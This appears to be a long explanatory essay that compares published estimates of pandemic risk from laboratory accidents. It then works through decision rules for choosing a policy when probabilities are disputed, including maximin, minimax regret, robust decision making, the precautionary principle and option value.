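From 2004 to 2010, American laboratories sent the CDC 639 reports of possible releases of tightly controlled pathogens. Eleven involved infections, none of which led to a death or a further case (Merler, Ajelli et al., 2013, *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*).

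Official counts miss some laboratory infections. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Supplementary material for “Human error in high-biocontainment labs”* (2019) describes past reporting to the NIH as sporadic and notes that a worker with an undetected infection goes home at the end of the day. *Assessing and managing the risks of potential pandemic pathogen research* (Rozell, 2015) cites a modelling estimate that 5 to 15 percent of escapes would go undetected. Influenza is especially easy to miss because a sick researcher could have caught it outside the laboratory.

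Some laboratory infections go unreported, so infections are more common than the record shows. But if most of the unreported infections did not spread to anyone else, the average infection is also less dangerous than the recorded ones suggest. Under-reporting is therefore strong evidence of poor oversight, but weaker evidence that the total pandemic risk is higher than estimated.

### Estimates for a single laboratory

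The best-known estimate concerns influenza strains that are both deadly and contagious. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, based it on American records for select agents, the pathogens and toxins under the strictest federal controls. Laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels, reported four infections. Dividing these by 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory operating for one year is one laboratory-year) gives a 0.2 percent chance of an infection per laboratory-year. The figure is meant as a minimum because the 2,044 laboratory-years also include laboratories at other safety levels.

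Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied this infection rate by a 5 to 60 percent chance, taken from published models, that one infected worker would start uncontrolled global spread. This gave a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year. They did the same calculation with records from the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, whose laboratories had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, and got a 0.05 to 0.6 percent chance of a pandemic per full-time worker per year.

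They estimated a possible death toll of 2 million to 1.4 billion. The lower figure looks like a slip, since their own inputs (24 percent of 7 billion people infected, 1 percent of them dying) give about 17 million. Their lowest estimate of the expected toll was still 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year.

Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam did some of the disputed influenza work, replied in January 2015 that the risk was negligible. None of the infections in the American records involved a virus, so he started with a rate below one per 70,000 worker-years. He divided this by at least 10 for his laboratory's extra equipment and training, and reduced it further for vaccination and antiviral drugs. He then cut the chance of onward spread 100-fold because treated workers would shed less virus, another 100-fold for quarantine, and by half because the viruses had adapted to ferrets. For ten workers,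 these assumptions give less than one infection with onward spread in 33 billion years.

Lipsitch and Inglesby called several of these factors arbitrary in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*. Many workers in the American records already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so reducing the rate again for those protections counts them twice. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought treatment and vaccination would cut infectiousness by a factor of 5 to 8 at best, and only if someone noticed the infection in time. They also objected to how Fouchier used a count of zero. If no event is seen in *n* laboratory-years, the usual 95 percent confidence interval still allows a rate of up to 3/*n*. Even if all 2,044 laboratory-years had involved viruses, the true rate could be as high as 0.15 percent, not much below the 0.2 percent that Fouchier rejected.

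The most damaging objection is that accidents can bypass every safeguard in Fouchier's list. In three CDC incidents in 2014, staff sent dangerous material to other laboratories because they thought it was harmless or did not know it was contaminated. Vaccinating people in the laboratory that sent the material does not protect people who open the package elsewhere. Even a one-in-a-billion chance per year that such a mistake would start an outbreak would be more than 30 times Fouchier's entire estimate.

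### The government's own assessment

The NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, for a more thorough assessment. Gryphon divided the path to a pandemic into an infection outside containment, an outbreak that escapes local control, and the consequences of global spread. It mapped the combinations of equipment failure and human error that could infect someone, interviewed laboratory staff, and simulated how outbreaks grow. According to Casagrande, who led the study, a SARS laboratory has about 3 percent of the infection risk of a seasonal influenza laboratory, which works at a lower safety level.

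Gryphon could compare risks in this way, but it could not confidently estimate their size. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017) explained that the NIH had asked for an absolute figure, but the data needed to calculate one did not exist. Human error was the main source of risk. In one scenario, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than an exhaust fan was to fail. Yet the team found only one set of measurements of human error from biological laboratories and had to take most error rates from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power.

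Gryphon's team knew of no infections in about 100 mostly seasonal influenza laboratories over 20 years. As an illustration, the team calculated that if three infections had gone unreported, these laboratories could start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years.

Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, considered three infections a low guess and criticised Gryphon for ignoring the CDC's accident data. Klotz, who wanted a ban on the riskiest influenza work, argued that Gryphon had unnecessarily required a local outbreak before a pandemic, and that removing this step would make the estimated risk about 50 times higher. Even with Gryphon's figures, Klotz calculated 16 expected deaths per laboratory-year for a contagious bird flu that kills 5 percent of patients. Even a very small chance of a pandemic can be unacceptable if it could kill 90 million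 people.

| Estimate | Infection, per laboratory-year | Chance that an infection spreads widely | Both, per laboratory-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 0.2% | 5–60% | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Klotz, with Gryphon's figures | 0.0045% | 0.4% | About 1 in 5.6 million |
| Fouchier | Under 0.0001% | Under 0.003% | Under 1 in 33 billion |

Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is about 40 million times Fouchier's. The choice of starting infection rate accounts for only a factor of 14. The remaining factor of nearly 3 million comes from six reductions for safeguards and ferret adaptation, which Fouchier multiplied together as if they could not all fail at once. That assumption is the weak point of his estimate, as it is of the nuclear industry's very low accident figures. But Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate may well be too high for an unusually careful laboratory, and they accepted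 that their numbers might overstate the risk and listed reasons why.

A newer model supports the upper part of the range for one step. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) simulates a community of 1,000 people, including 20 laboratory workers, one of whom catches a virus like the original SARS-CoV-2. Without routine testing, at least 50 people were infected within 100 days in 42 percent of simulations. An outbreak of 50 people is not a pandemic, and the model doesn't estimate how often laboratory workers become infected. But the result suggests that Gryphon's 0.4 percent, which was based on seasonal influenza, would be far too low for a new virus to which nobody is immune.

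### How many laboratories, and how well governments oversee them

The total risk also depends on how many laboratories do such work. Merler and colleagues counted 38 laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest level, in 2010–11. Cohen and colleagues report 51 in operation in 2023, with three under construction and 15 planned, across 27 countries. Nobody knows how many level-3 laboratories there are, but there are at least thousands, including 1,362 in the United States in 2008. Most of them don't handle anything that could start a pandemic, so their number is a poor measure of danger.

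Oversight varies between countries. In 2021, Koblentz and the biosecurity researcher Filippa Lentzos found that only about a quarter of the countries that had or planned level-4 laboratories scored high for biosafety and biosecurity in the Global Health Security Index. These scores mostly reflect whether a country has suitable laws, agencies and training requirements, so a high score doesn't show that laboratories follow the rules. Nobody has good enough accident data to check whether high-scoring countries have fewer escapes.

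The United States has some of the most detailed rules, but no single body assesses the combined risk from all its high-containment laboratories. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly asked for one. According to its report *High Risk Research* (2026), there was still no such body in December 2025, although federal departments had carried out 49 of GAO's 58 recommendations on pathogen research from the past decade.

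Risk estimates for individual laboratories can be scaled up to a rough worldwide hazard rate. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* interprets Gryphon's work as a 0.002 to 0.1 percent yearly chance of a pandemic from laboratory accidents in the United States, and assumes that a quarter of the relevant research happens there. That implies about 0.08 to 4 percent per decade worldwide. Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates give a similar or higher figure. Cohen and colleagues cite a count of 14 laboratories that worked on contagious bird flu in 2017. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, those laboratories would have a 1.4 to 13 percent chance of starting a pandemic in a decade. Klotz later calculated about 5 percent for the same laboratories.

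All of these estimates are below Scott Alexander's starting figure of about 20 percent, and most are well above the sceptic's one chance in a thousand. The ranges are too wide to show whether a very expensive reform is worthwhile, but they are enough to judge cheap ones. In 2017 Ritterson and Casagrande proposed spending $5 million a year on biosafety research and accident tracking. If a pandemic costs $10 trillion, accidents at the lowest worldwide rate, 0.08 percent per decade, would cost an expected $8 billion per decade. The programme would pay for itself by preventing less than 1 percent of that loss. On this evidence, there was already a strong case for better reporting and research before 2020, but nobody had the figures needed to justify broad bans.

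### Is nature the larger danger?

Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks policymakers have their priorities wrong. She told Undark that the research they worry about is far less dangerous than the viruses evolving in "nature's gigantic lab".

The historical record supports her on the size of the risk. Koblentz counts five viral pandemics from animals in the past 100 years. Even if COVID-19 is one of them and turns out to have been a leak, the other four amount to roughly a one-in-three chance of a natural pandemic per decade. That is more than twice the highest laboratory estimate here and hundreds of times the lowest. Fouchier makes the same comparison for influenza alone, using a rate of one natural pandemic about every 30 years. The gap could narrow as more laboratories open, though Koblentz expects natural outbreaks to become more frequent too.

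A smaller risk can still deserve attention first if it is cheaper to reduce. A few governments and institutions pay for most research on dangerous pathogens, and they know where the laboratories are. Preventing natural pandemics means changing how people farm, trade and live near wild animals in many countries. Governments can do both, and laboratory safety costs little enough that they can fund it without cutting the budget for monitoring animal viruses.

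Gronvall's argument is much stronger against rules that stop useful research. If a ban delayed a vaccine or left scientists less able to recognise a dangerous new virus, it could increase the larger risk from natural outbreaks while reducing the smaller risk from laboratory accidents. Undark reports that the 2014 funding pause held up influenza projects that officials later judged low-risk. But it is uncertain how much protection such research provides. GAO found that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people, but found no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments.

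Some precautions avoid this trade-off almost entirely. In Cohen and colleagues' simulations, testing laboratory workers once a week cut the chance of a large outbreak after an infection from 42 percent to between 20 and 30 percent, depending on the accuracy of the test and how quickly infected workers isolated. The simulations did not include false alarms, which would take up some working time in real laboratories, but no experiment would have to stop permanently.

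## Rules for choosing a policy when probabilities are disputed

Experts on laboratory accidents have published risk estimates for a single laboratory that differ by a factor of about 40 million. If a government bases a policy on one of these estimates, qualified people will say it chose the wrong one. The White House has reviewed the cost-benefit analysis behind every significant American regulation since 1981, but Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) points out that the method has a blind spot for risks whose probabilities nobody can quantify with reasonable confidence. *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022) gives runaway AI and pandemics caused by new viruses as examples.

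Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing a policy without agreed probabilities. These rules can lead to different policies from the same facts, so a government that gives up on probabilities still has to choose a rule.

### Three policies and two hazard rates

The earlier invented laboratory example can show where the rules differ. A research-related pandemic again costs $10 trillion. This time the experts agree that the hazard rate is either high, at 20 percent per decade, or low, at 0.5 percent, but they disagree about how likely each is. The government can do nothing, or it can adopt the moderate reform, which costs $60 billion a decade and prevents 30 percent of the expected pandemic losses. It can also ban a broad class of experiments, which costs $400 billion a decade, mostly in lost medical knowledge, and prevents 60 percent of the losses. The table adds each policy's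 cost to the expected losses it fails to prevent.

| Policy | Loss if the hazard is high ($ billions per decade) | Loss if the hazard is low | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2,000 | 50 | 800 |
| Moderate reform | 1,460 | 95 | 260 |
| Ban | 1,200 | 420 | 370 |

Some policies are bad enough to reject without any special rule. The economist Manski (2024), in *Credible Planning under Uncertainty*, calls a policy weakly dominated if some alternative is at least as good in every scenario and better in at least one. A clumsy reform that cost $100 billion and prevented only 20 percent of the losses would lose $1,700 billion in one scenario and $140 billion in the other, more than the moderate reform in each case. None of the three policies in the table is dominated, so choosing among them requires a further rule.

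The usual method is to compare expected values. The government multiplies each loss by the probability of its scenario, adds up the results and chooses the policy with the smallest total. If *p* is the probability that the hazard is high, the expected losses in billions of dollars are

$$\text{nothing: } 50 + 1950p \qquad \text{reform: } 95 + 1365p \qquad \text{ban: } 420 + 780p$$

Moderate reform has the smallest expected loss when *p* is between about 8 and 56 percent. Below that range doing nothing is best, and above it the ban is best.

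An expert who puts the chance of a high hazard at 10 percent and another who puts it at 50 percent should both support the reform, even before they settle their disagreement. The ban makes sense only to someone who thinks the high hazard is more likely than not, because it would do so much harm if the hazard is low. People who disagree about the size of a risk can often still agree on modest measures, but whether a drastic measure is justified usually depends on who is right.

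The limits of 8 and 56 percent correspond to average hazard rates of 2 and about 11 percent per decade. The worldwide estimates based on accident records run from about 0.08 to 13 percent. Only the very top of that range would justify this ban, but Scott Alexander's starting figure of 21.5 percent would easily justify it.

### Maximin and minimax regret

A government that follows the maximin rule ignores probabilities. It finds the worst outcome of each policy and chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. All three policies do worst when the hazard is high, so the government compares losses of 2,000, 1,460 and 1,200 and chooses the ban. Even if every expert agreed that the chance of a high hazard was one in a million, the government would still choose the ban, which would have an expected loss of about $420 billion a decade, over a policy with an expected loss of $50 billion.

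The statistician Leonard Savage called maximin "ultra-pessimistic" in 1951 (quoted in lecture slides from cemmap, a British centre for econometrics). He complained that in some cases a person who followed the rule would act as if completely ignorant, however much relevant evidence they had. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, show that under maximin, ignoring all the data is optimal in a large class of problems where data can narrow the possibilities but not settle the question. A regulator that used maximin in such a problem could collect accident reports for decades and never find a reason to change its policy.

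Savage thought better of minimax regret. To apply it, the government finds the best policy for each scenario and works out how far every other policy falls short of it, which is the regret. It then notes the largest regret of each policy and chooses the policy for which that figure is smallest:

$$\min_{a}\ \max_{s}\ \Big[L(a,s) - \min_{b} L(b,s)\Big]$$

Here *L(a,s)* is the loss from policy *a* in scenario *s*, and *b* ranges over the available policies. If the hazard is high, the ban is best, so doing nothing has a regret of 800 and the reform has a regret of 260. If the hazard is low, doing nothing is best, so the reform has a regret of 45 and the ban has a regret of 370. The largest regret is therefore 800 for doing nothing, 260 for the reform and 370 for the ban, so the government chooses moderate reform.

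Manski has used minimax regret to study vaccination, medical treatment and climate policy. It appeals to him because a policy with a small maximum regret is close to the best available whatever the truth turns out to be. Maximin doesn't guarantee this, since it can lead a government to accept any loss in other cases to improve the worst case slightly.

The rule also tends to favour mixing policies. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, shows that a planner who must treat many similar people without knowing which of two treatments is better should give each treatment to some of them. Some people will then certainly get the worse treatment, but not everyone will. If costs and risks are proportional to the number of laboratories, a government could impose the ban on about 37 percent of them and the moderate reform on the rest, which would reduce the largest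 regret from $260 billion to about $164 billion. But if researchers simply moved the banned experiments to the other laboratories, the government would pay for a partial ban and get little protection.

Minimax regret has some strange results too. Montiel Olea and colleagues find that when the data leave enough uncertainty about a policy's effects, infinitely many decision rules are optimal by this standard, and all of them sometimes pick the policy at random. A legislature would probably struggle to justify a random choice to voters.

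### Low-regret does not mean no-regret

The moderate reform is a low-regret policy. If the hazard is low, the government spends $60 billion to save $15 billion, so it loses $45 billion compared with doing nothing. That loss is small relative to the sums at stake if the hazard is high.

A no-regret policy would do at least as well as every alternative, whether the hazard is low or high. The reform doesn't meet that standard, because doing nothing is better if the hazard is low and the ban is better if it is high. A politician who calls such a reform "no-regret" is wrongly claiming that its opponents cannot turn out to be right.

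Whether a policy is no-regret also depends on the alternatives. If the same reform cost only $10 billion, its losses would be $1,410 billion and $45 billion. It would then beat doing nothing in both scenarios, but the ban would still beat it if the hazard were high. The policies most likely to be no-regret are small additions that a government can combine with any of its main options. The $5 million a year that Ritterson and Casagrande proposed for biosafety research and accident tracking is probably one, because it costs so little and a government could fund it alongside either a reform or a ban.

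A low-regret policy can also be nearly useless. A token reform that cost $5 billion and prevented 1 percent of the losses would have a regret of only $4.5 billion if the hazard were low, but $785 billion if it were high, almost as much as doing nothing. It would be low-regret but not robust. This is a danger in politics because measures that cost little and achieve little are often the easiest to pass.

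### Robust decision making

Most policy problems have too many uncertain factors to fit into a table with two columns. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed robust decision making for such problems. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes it as running the usual analysis backwards. Analysts start with a proposed policy and look for the futures in which it would fail, rather than predicting the future and then looking for the best policy.

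The people involved in the decision first agree on their goals, the options and the main uncertainties. Analysts then run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, testing a policy against a different set of assumptions each time. They look for conditions shared by the runs in which the policy fails. The decision-makers then consider changes that would prevent those failures, weigh the benefits of each change against its costs, and test the revised policy in the same way.

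In 2007, RAND used this method to test a Southern California water agency's 25-year plan, which ignored climate change. RAND ran the plan through 200 cases, and in 120 of them it cost at least 20 percent more than the agency expected. These failures mostly required three things together: much less rain, less of it soaking into the ground, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than planners had assumed. If the agency checked its supplies every five years and corrected any large shortfall, the number of expensive cases fell to about 30. With some extra early investment in recycling and water storage, it fell to 25. According to Lempert and colleagues, the new plan won support even from customers who doubted climate change, who could accept it without changing their minds about the climate.

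After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks, and in 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew the programme. RAND varied 17 uncertain factors and found that whether the programme would save taxpayers money depended mainly on the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion and on how much Congress would pay uninsured owners afterwards. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had assumed that Congress would pay these owners nothing, and so concluded that the programme would cost taxpayers money. Under almost any other assumption about compensation, it would save them money. Analysts can use this method to find which disputed questions affect the choice of policy and which can be left unsettled.

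In *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, Popper (2022) argues that prediction fails when decision-makers need it most, such as when people fundamentally disagree about what the available data mean. American agencies disagree in this way about COVID-19's origin, as do people arguing over AI safety tests. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) adds that searching for better predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous.

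A robust policy has small regret across a wide range of futures, but someone still has to decide how small is small enough. In the laboratory example, if the government will accept only a policy within $200 billion of the best one in each scenario, nothing qualifies. At $300 billion, only moderate reform qualifies, and at $400 billion the ban does too. There is also little evidence about how well policies chosen this way turn out. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, note that the method is too new for anyone to have observed its long-run results, and that existing evaluations are mostly about how people use the tools and what they think of them.

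### The scenarios and options on the list

Someone who refuses to assign probabilities still has to decide which scenarios to include in the table, and that choice can matter as much as the probabilities would have. The next table keeps the low hazard at 0.5 percent per decade and changes only the high one.

| Highest hazard rate considered, per decade | Choice under maximin | Choice under minimax regret |
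|---|---|---|
| 4% | Moderate reform | Moderate reform |
| 20% | Ban | Moderate reform |
| 33% | Ban | Ban |

The 4 percent rate is the top of the worldwide range based on Gryphon Scientific's assessment, and 33 percent is the rate in Alexander's theory that leaks are common. Minimax regret leads to moderate reform if the highest hazard considered is between 3.5 and about 24 percent. Below that range it leads to doing nothing, and above it to the ban. So two experts who have agreed to stop arguing about probabilities can still have a similar argument about whether 33 percent is plausible enough to include. Manski accepts that any list of rates to consider is subjective and asks planners to base it on credible theory and evidence. That is reasonable, but people can still disagree about which evidence is credible.

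Maximin and expected-value calculations both need a list of scenarios. Under maximin, the likelihood of a listed scenario doesn't matter, while an expected-value calculation gives a far-fetched scenario little weight unless its losses are enormous.

Analysts who use robust decision making can reintroduce probabilities unintentionally. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that judging a policy by the share of futures in which it succeeds amounts to treating every future as equally likely, though they think defenders of the method may have an answer. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls the assumption of equal probabilities essentially arbitrary. The laboratory example shows why. If the government treats the high and low hazards as equally likely, the reform has the lowest expected loss. An analyst might then split the high hazard into two scenarios,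 one in which infected workers cause most escapes and another in which contaminated shipments do. If all three scenarios get equal weight, the chance of a high hazard rises to two in three, and the ban has the lowest expected loss even though there is no new evidence about laboratories.

Minimax regret has a different problem, which is that its choice can depend on which options are listed. Suppose someone adds a stricter ban that costs $900 billion a decade and prevents 95 percent of the losses. Including the remaining losses, the total is $1,000 billion if the hazard is high and $902.5 billion if it is low.

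| Policy | Largest regret with three options | Largest regret with four |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 800 | 1,000 |
| Moderate reform | 260 | 460 |
| Ban | 370 | 370 |
| Stricter ban | – | 852.5 |

The stricter ban is now the best option in the high-hazard scenario, so the moderate reform falls further short of the best than before. The government switches from the reform to the first ban, even though it doesn't choose the stricter ban and the losses from the other policies haven't changed.

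Under minimax regret, adding an undesirable option can change the choice among the others. In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a very serious defect, because such an option shouldn't affect that choice. The economist Ken Binmore later called it "Death to minimax regret". Manski replies that consistency across different lists of options has no value in itself. A government faces one actual list, and if minimax regret selects a single policy from it, no other policy on the list dominates that one. The economist Amartya Sen also argued that this kind of consistency can't be judged apart from the context of the decision.

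Manski's reply works better for a doctor choosing between known treatments than for a legislature, because in politics the people who want a particular result often help write the list of options. If officials followed minimax regret, campaigners for the ban could get it by proposing something harsher that they didn't expect to pass. Officials could guard against this by considering only options the government could adopt, as Manski recommends, but then they would have to argue about which options are realistic. Expected value isn't open to this tactic, because adding the stricter ban changes the choice only if the high hazard is more than about 71 percent likely, and then the government chooses the stricter ban itself.

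### The precautionary principle

Treaties and statutes rarely mention maximin or regret, but many contain some form of the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators may or must act against a danger before anyone has proved it. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) reports versions of it in at least fourteen international documents.

Versions of the precautionary principle differ greatly in strength. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version is weak because it only removes an excuse for inaction. The Wingspread Declaration, issued by a meeting of environmentalists in 1998, covers any threat of harm to health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on those who want to carry out an activity. The strongest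 versions prohibit an activity until its supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk. Between these extremes, regulators might require a margin of safety or the best available protective technology.

Sunstein accepts the weak version, which is close to a truism but useful because some people do demand certainty. In a 1998 poll, almost a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we were sure it was a problem. The same reasoning applies to people who want proof of a lab leak before paying for better accident reporting. But the weak version doesn't specify how much a government should spend, so it can't settle the choice between the reform and the ban.

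A strong version of the precautionary principle would stop a line of pathogen research until scientists could show that it had no appreciable risk. They could hardly ever show this from accident records, because even a long record without accidents can't rule out a low accident rate, and a very low rate may still be an appreciable risk if the virus could kill millions.

Sunstein's main objection is that the strong principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because each creates some risk. Banning research could prevent a laboratory accident but leave the world without a vaccine when the next natural pandemic arrives. In a third scenario, laboratories are safe and the banned experiments would have saved an expected $2,000 billion in a natural pandemic. Adding this scenario to the example raises the ban's worst-case loss to $2,400 billion, compared with $2,000 billion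 for doing nothing and $1,460 billion for the reform. A government following maximin would then switch from the ban to the reform.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give clear guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, tend to assume that nature is benign, and worry about dangers that come easily to mind. All three tendencies plausibly affect how people judge pathogen research. People can picture a virus escaping from a laboratory much more easily than patients dying because nobody did an experiment.

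One response is to reserve the precautionary principle for catastrophes. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) defends precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophic outcomes are possible. People sometimes underestimate the value of avoiding a small chance of an enormous loss, and politicians are tempted to delay when the costs come now and the benefits come much later. In some cases, nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

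The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower test, which Sunstein's 2024 article examines. Gardiner would apply maximin only when three conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice hold: there are no reliable probabilities, the alternatives to precaution could lead to an outcome that people can hardly accept, and people care little about the gains they would give up by playing safe. The threat must also be realistic. In Gardiner's example, one option yields either $100 or a bullet, and the other yields either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Nearly everyone who had no idea of the odds would give up the chance of an extra $50 to avoid the bullet.

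The precautions people argue about usually require giving up far more than $50. Sunstein objects that Gardiner's test risks being trivial, since everyone agrees on removing a possible catastrophe when doing so sacrifices almost nothing. Eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, so a government can't claim to care little about what it gives up. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops met the conditions, an example Sunstein considers badly out of date. His criticism of that example is a reason to be cautious about declaring that a new technology has little to offer.

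Restricting the principle to catastrophes doesn't remove the conflict over pathogen research either, because a natural pandemic is also a catastrophe. The restriction works best for measures that reduce one catastrophic risk without increasing another, such as weekly testing of laboratory workers. A ban on a broad class of experiments meets that condition only if its supporters can show that the research has little value against natural outbreaks.

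Sunstein's view of maximin has stayed mixed. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general but attractive under certain conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. The 2024 article suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by avoiding it. Officials can sometimes answer both questions without probabilities. If a new technology might bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million, officials following maximin would ban it, which is plainly foolish. The rule is much more attractive when the worst case threatens lives and people would lose little by avoiding it.

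### The Bayesian reply

Many economists think it is a mistake to look for rules that do without probabilities. Milton Friedman, following Savage's later work, held that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. By 1954 Savage had set out principles of consistent choice and proved that anyone who obeys them acts as if they were maximising expected value, where the value of an outcome is how much they care about it.

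Related results, known as complete class theorems, show that in many settings an expected-value calculation would support any choice worth considering, given some set of probabilities. In the original table of three policies, a government that adopts the ban is acting as if the high hazard were at least 56 percent likely, whatever rule it cites, and a government that does nothing is acting as if the figure were below 8 percent. The philosopher John Broome therefore advises policymakers on climate change to "do your best with probabilities" and maximise expected value.

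The reply is useful because it makes people defend assumptions they would otherwise leave unstated. A minister who can't defend a probability of 56 percent should at least have to explain why the ban is still right. But the theorems don't show which probabilities are credible. Manski makes this objection, and Sunstein illustrates it with an urn of 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportions. A person's bet on drawing a blue ball is no evidence of how many balls are blue. Daniel Ellsberg, an economist who studied such bets, observed in 1961 that many thoughtful people deliberately break Savage's principles when the odds are unclear and don't change their minds on reflection.

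Mogensen and Thorstad also describe a practical worry that a policy which looks best on someone's best guess may be disastrous on other probabilities that fit the evidence equally well. If the government's best guess is that the high hazard is 60 percent likely, the ban's expected losses are only $26 billion lower than the reform's. Choosing the ban for that advantage looks reckless, because its expected losses are $296 billion higher than the reform's if the right figure is 5 percent.

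A careful Bayesian would agree, but would say the mistake is using 60 percent while taking 5 percent seriously as an alternative. If the two figures seem equally credible, the overall probability is 32.5 percent and the reform is clearly best. An expected-value calculation can therefore capture much of the appeal of robust policies, as long as people include their doubts about their own estimates.

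The two camps can also share a method. Analysts can report the range of probabilities over which each policy is best, instead of a single probability, so that readers who disagree about the probabilities can use the same analysis. Robalino and Lempert did this in a climate policy study that Mogensen and Thorstad describe. They compared a carbon tax alone with a carbon tax plus technology subsidies, and mapped which was better for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that departs from standard assumptions. The combination was better when both probabilities were moderate or large.

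Sunstein thinks that complete ignorance of the probabilities is rare and that regulators can usually give at least an upper and a lower limit. Those limits are sometimes enough to choose a policy. If the experts agree only that the high hazard is between 10 and 50 percent likely, the moderate reform has the lowest expected loss across that whole range, so the rest of their dispute doesn't affect the choice. If they can't narrow the range beyond 10 to 90 percent, either the reform or the ban is consistent with the evidence. A minister who then chooses the ban should say openly whether the reason is a belief that the high hazard is likely or a willingness to give up a lot to make the worst case less bad.

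## Acting now or waiting to learn

A government can usually change its policy later. It can allow a technology this year and restrict it later, or hold it back until scientists know more. If useful information is likely to arrive, a policy the government can still change in response can be better than one with larger immediate benefits. Both sides of the debate over AI rules use this argument. Some people want companies to delay more powerful systems until researchers understand them, while others want legislators to delay new laws until they know what needs regulating.

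### Quasi-option value and real options

Economists studying wild land developed the idea that waiting to learn can have value. A government that floods a valley to build a dam can't get the valley back, but if it waits, it can still build the dam later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that preservation therefore has an extra value if people may later learn more about the consequences of building. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, calls this extra value quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is hard to undo and there is a chance to learn.

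Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out a closely related theory of business investment in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A company that builds a factory gives up the chance to wait and see whether demand holds up, so it should generally build only if it expects the factory to earn clearly more than it costs. Economists call the chance to invest later a real option, by analogy with financial options, which give their owner the right but not the obligation to buy something at a fixed price.

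### A two-period example

Suppose a new technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. It has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous, in which case deploying it in either period causes a permanent loss of 60. Deploying it now has an expected value of 20 − 0.3 × 60 = 2, so doing so passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

The government could instead hold the technology back for one period. Let λ be the chance that researchers find out in that time whether it is dangerous. If they find that it is safe, the government allows it in the second period and society gains 10. If they find that it is dangerous, the government keeps it off the market and society gains nothing. If they find no answer, deploying in the second period would be worth 10 − 18 = −8, so the government would still refuse. Holding back is therefore worth

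$$\lambda \times 0.7 \times 10 = 7\lambda$$

This is more than 2 only if λ is above 2/7, or about 0.29. A government that expects a 20% chance of an answer should deploy now, and one that expects a 50% chance should wait.

The quasi-option value here is 7λ, the amount that the prospect of learning adds to the value of holding back. A calculation in Dixit and Pindyck's style compares waiting with committing now, so it gives 7λ − 2 when waiting is better. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how the two approaches are related. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that quasi-option value is related to the value of information but distinct from it. In the example, an immediate answer would be worth 12, because the government could then expect a gain of 14 instead of 2. The same answer one period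 later would be worth only 5, because by then even a safe technology would have lost half of its useful life.

The chance of learning can make waiting the right choice only if the possible loss is between about 43 and 67. At a loss of 40, deploying now would be worth 8, and even a guaranteed answer wouldn't justify the delay. At 70, deploying now would be worth −1, so the government should refuse whether or not it expects to learn anything.

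Delay is easier to justify for a technology that will be useful for longer. If the benefits lasted ten periods and the possible loss were 300, deploying now would be worth 10 and waiting one period would be worth 63λ. The government should then wait if λ, the chance of an answer, is above about 16 percent, because a one-period delay gives up a tenth of the benefits rather than half.

### When no answer is coming

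If the question will never be answered, λ is zero and waiting for the answer has no value. This is a problem for anyone who would postpone laboratory reform until investigators settle COVID-19's origin. Each year without an answer makes it less reasonable to expect one the next year.

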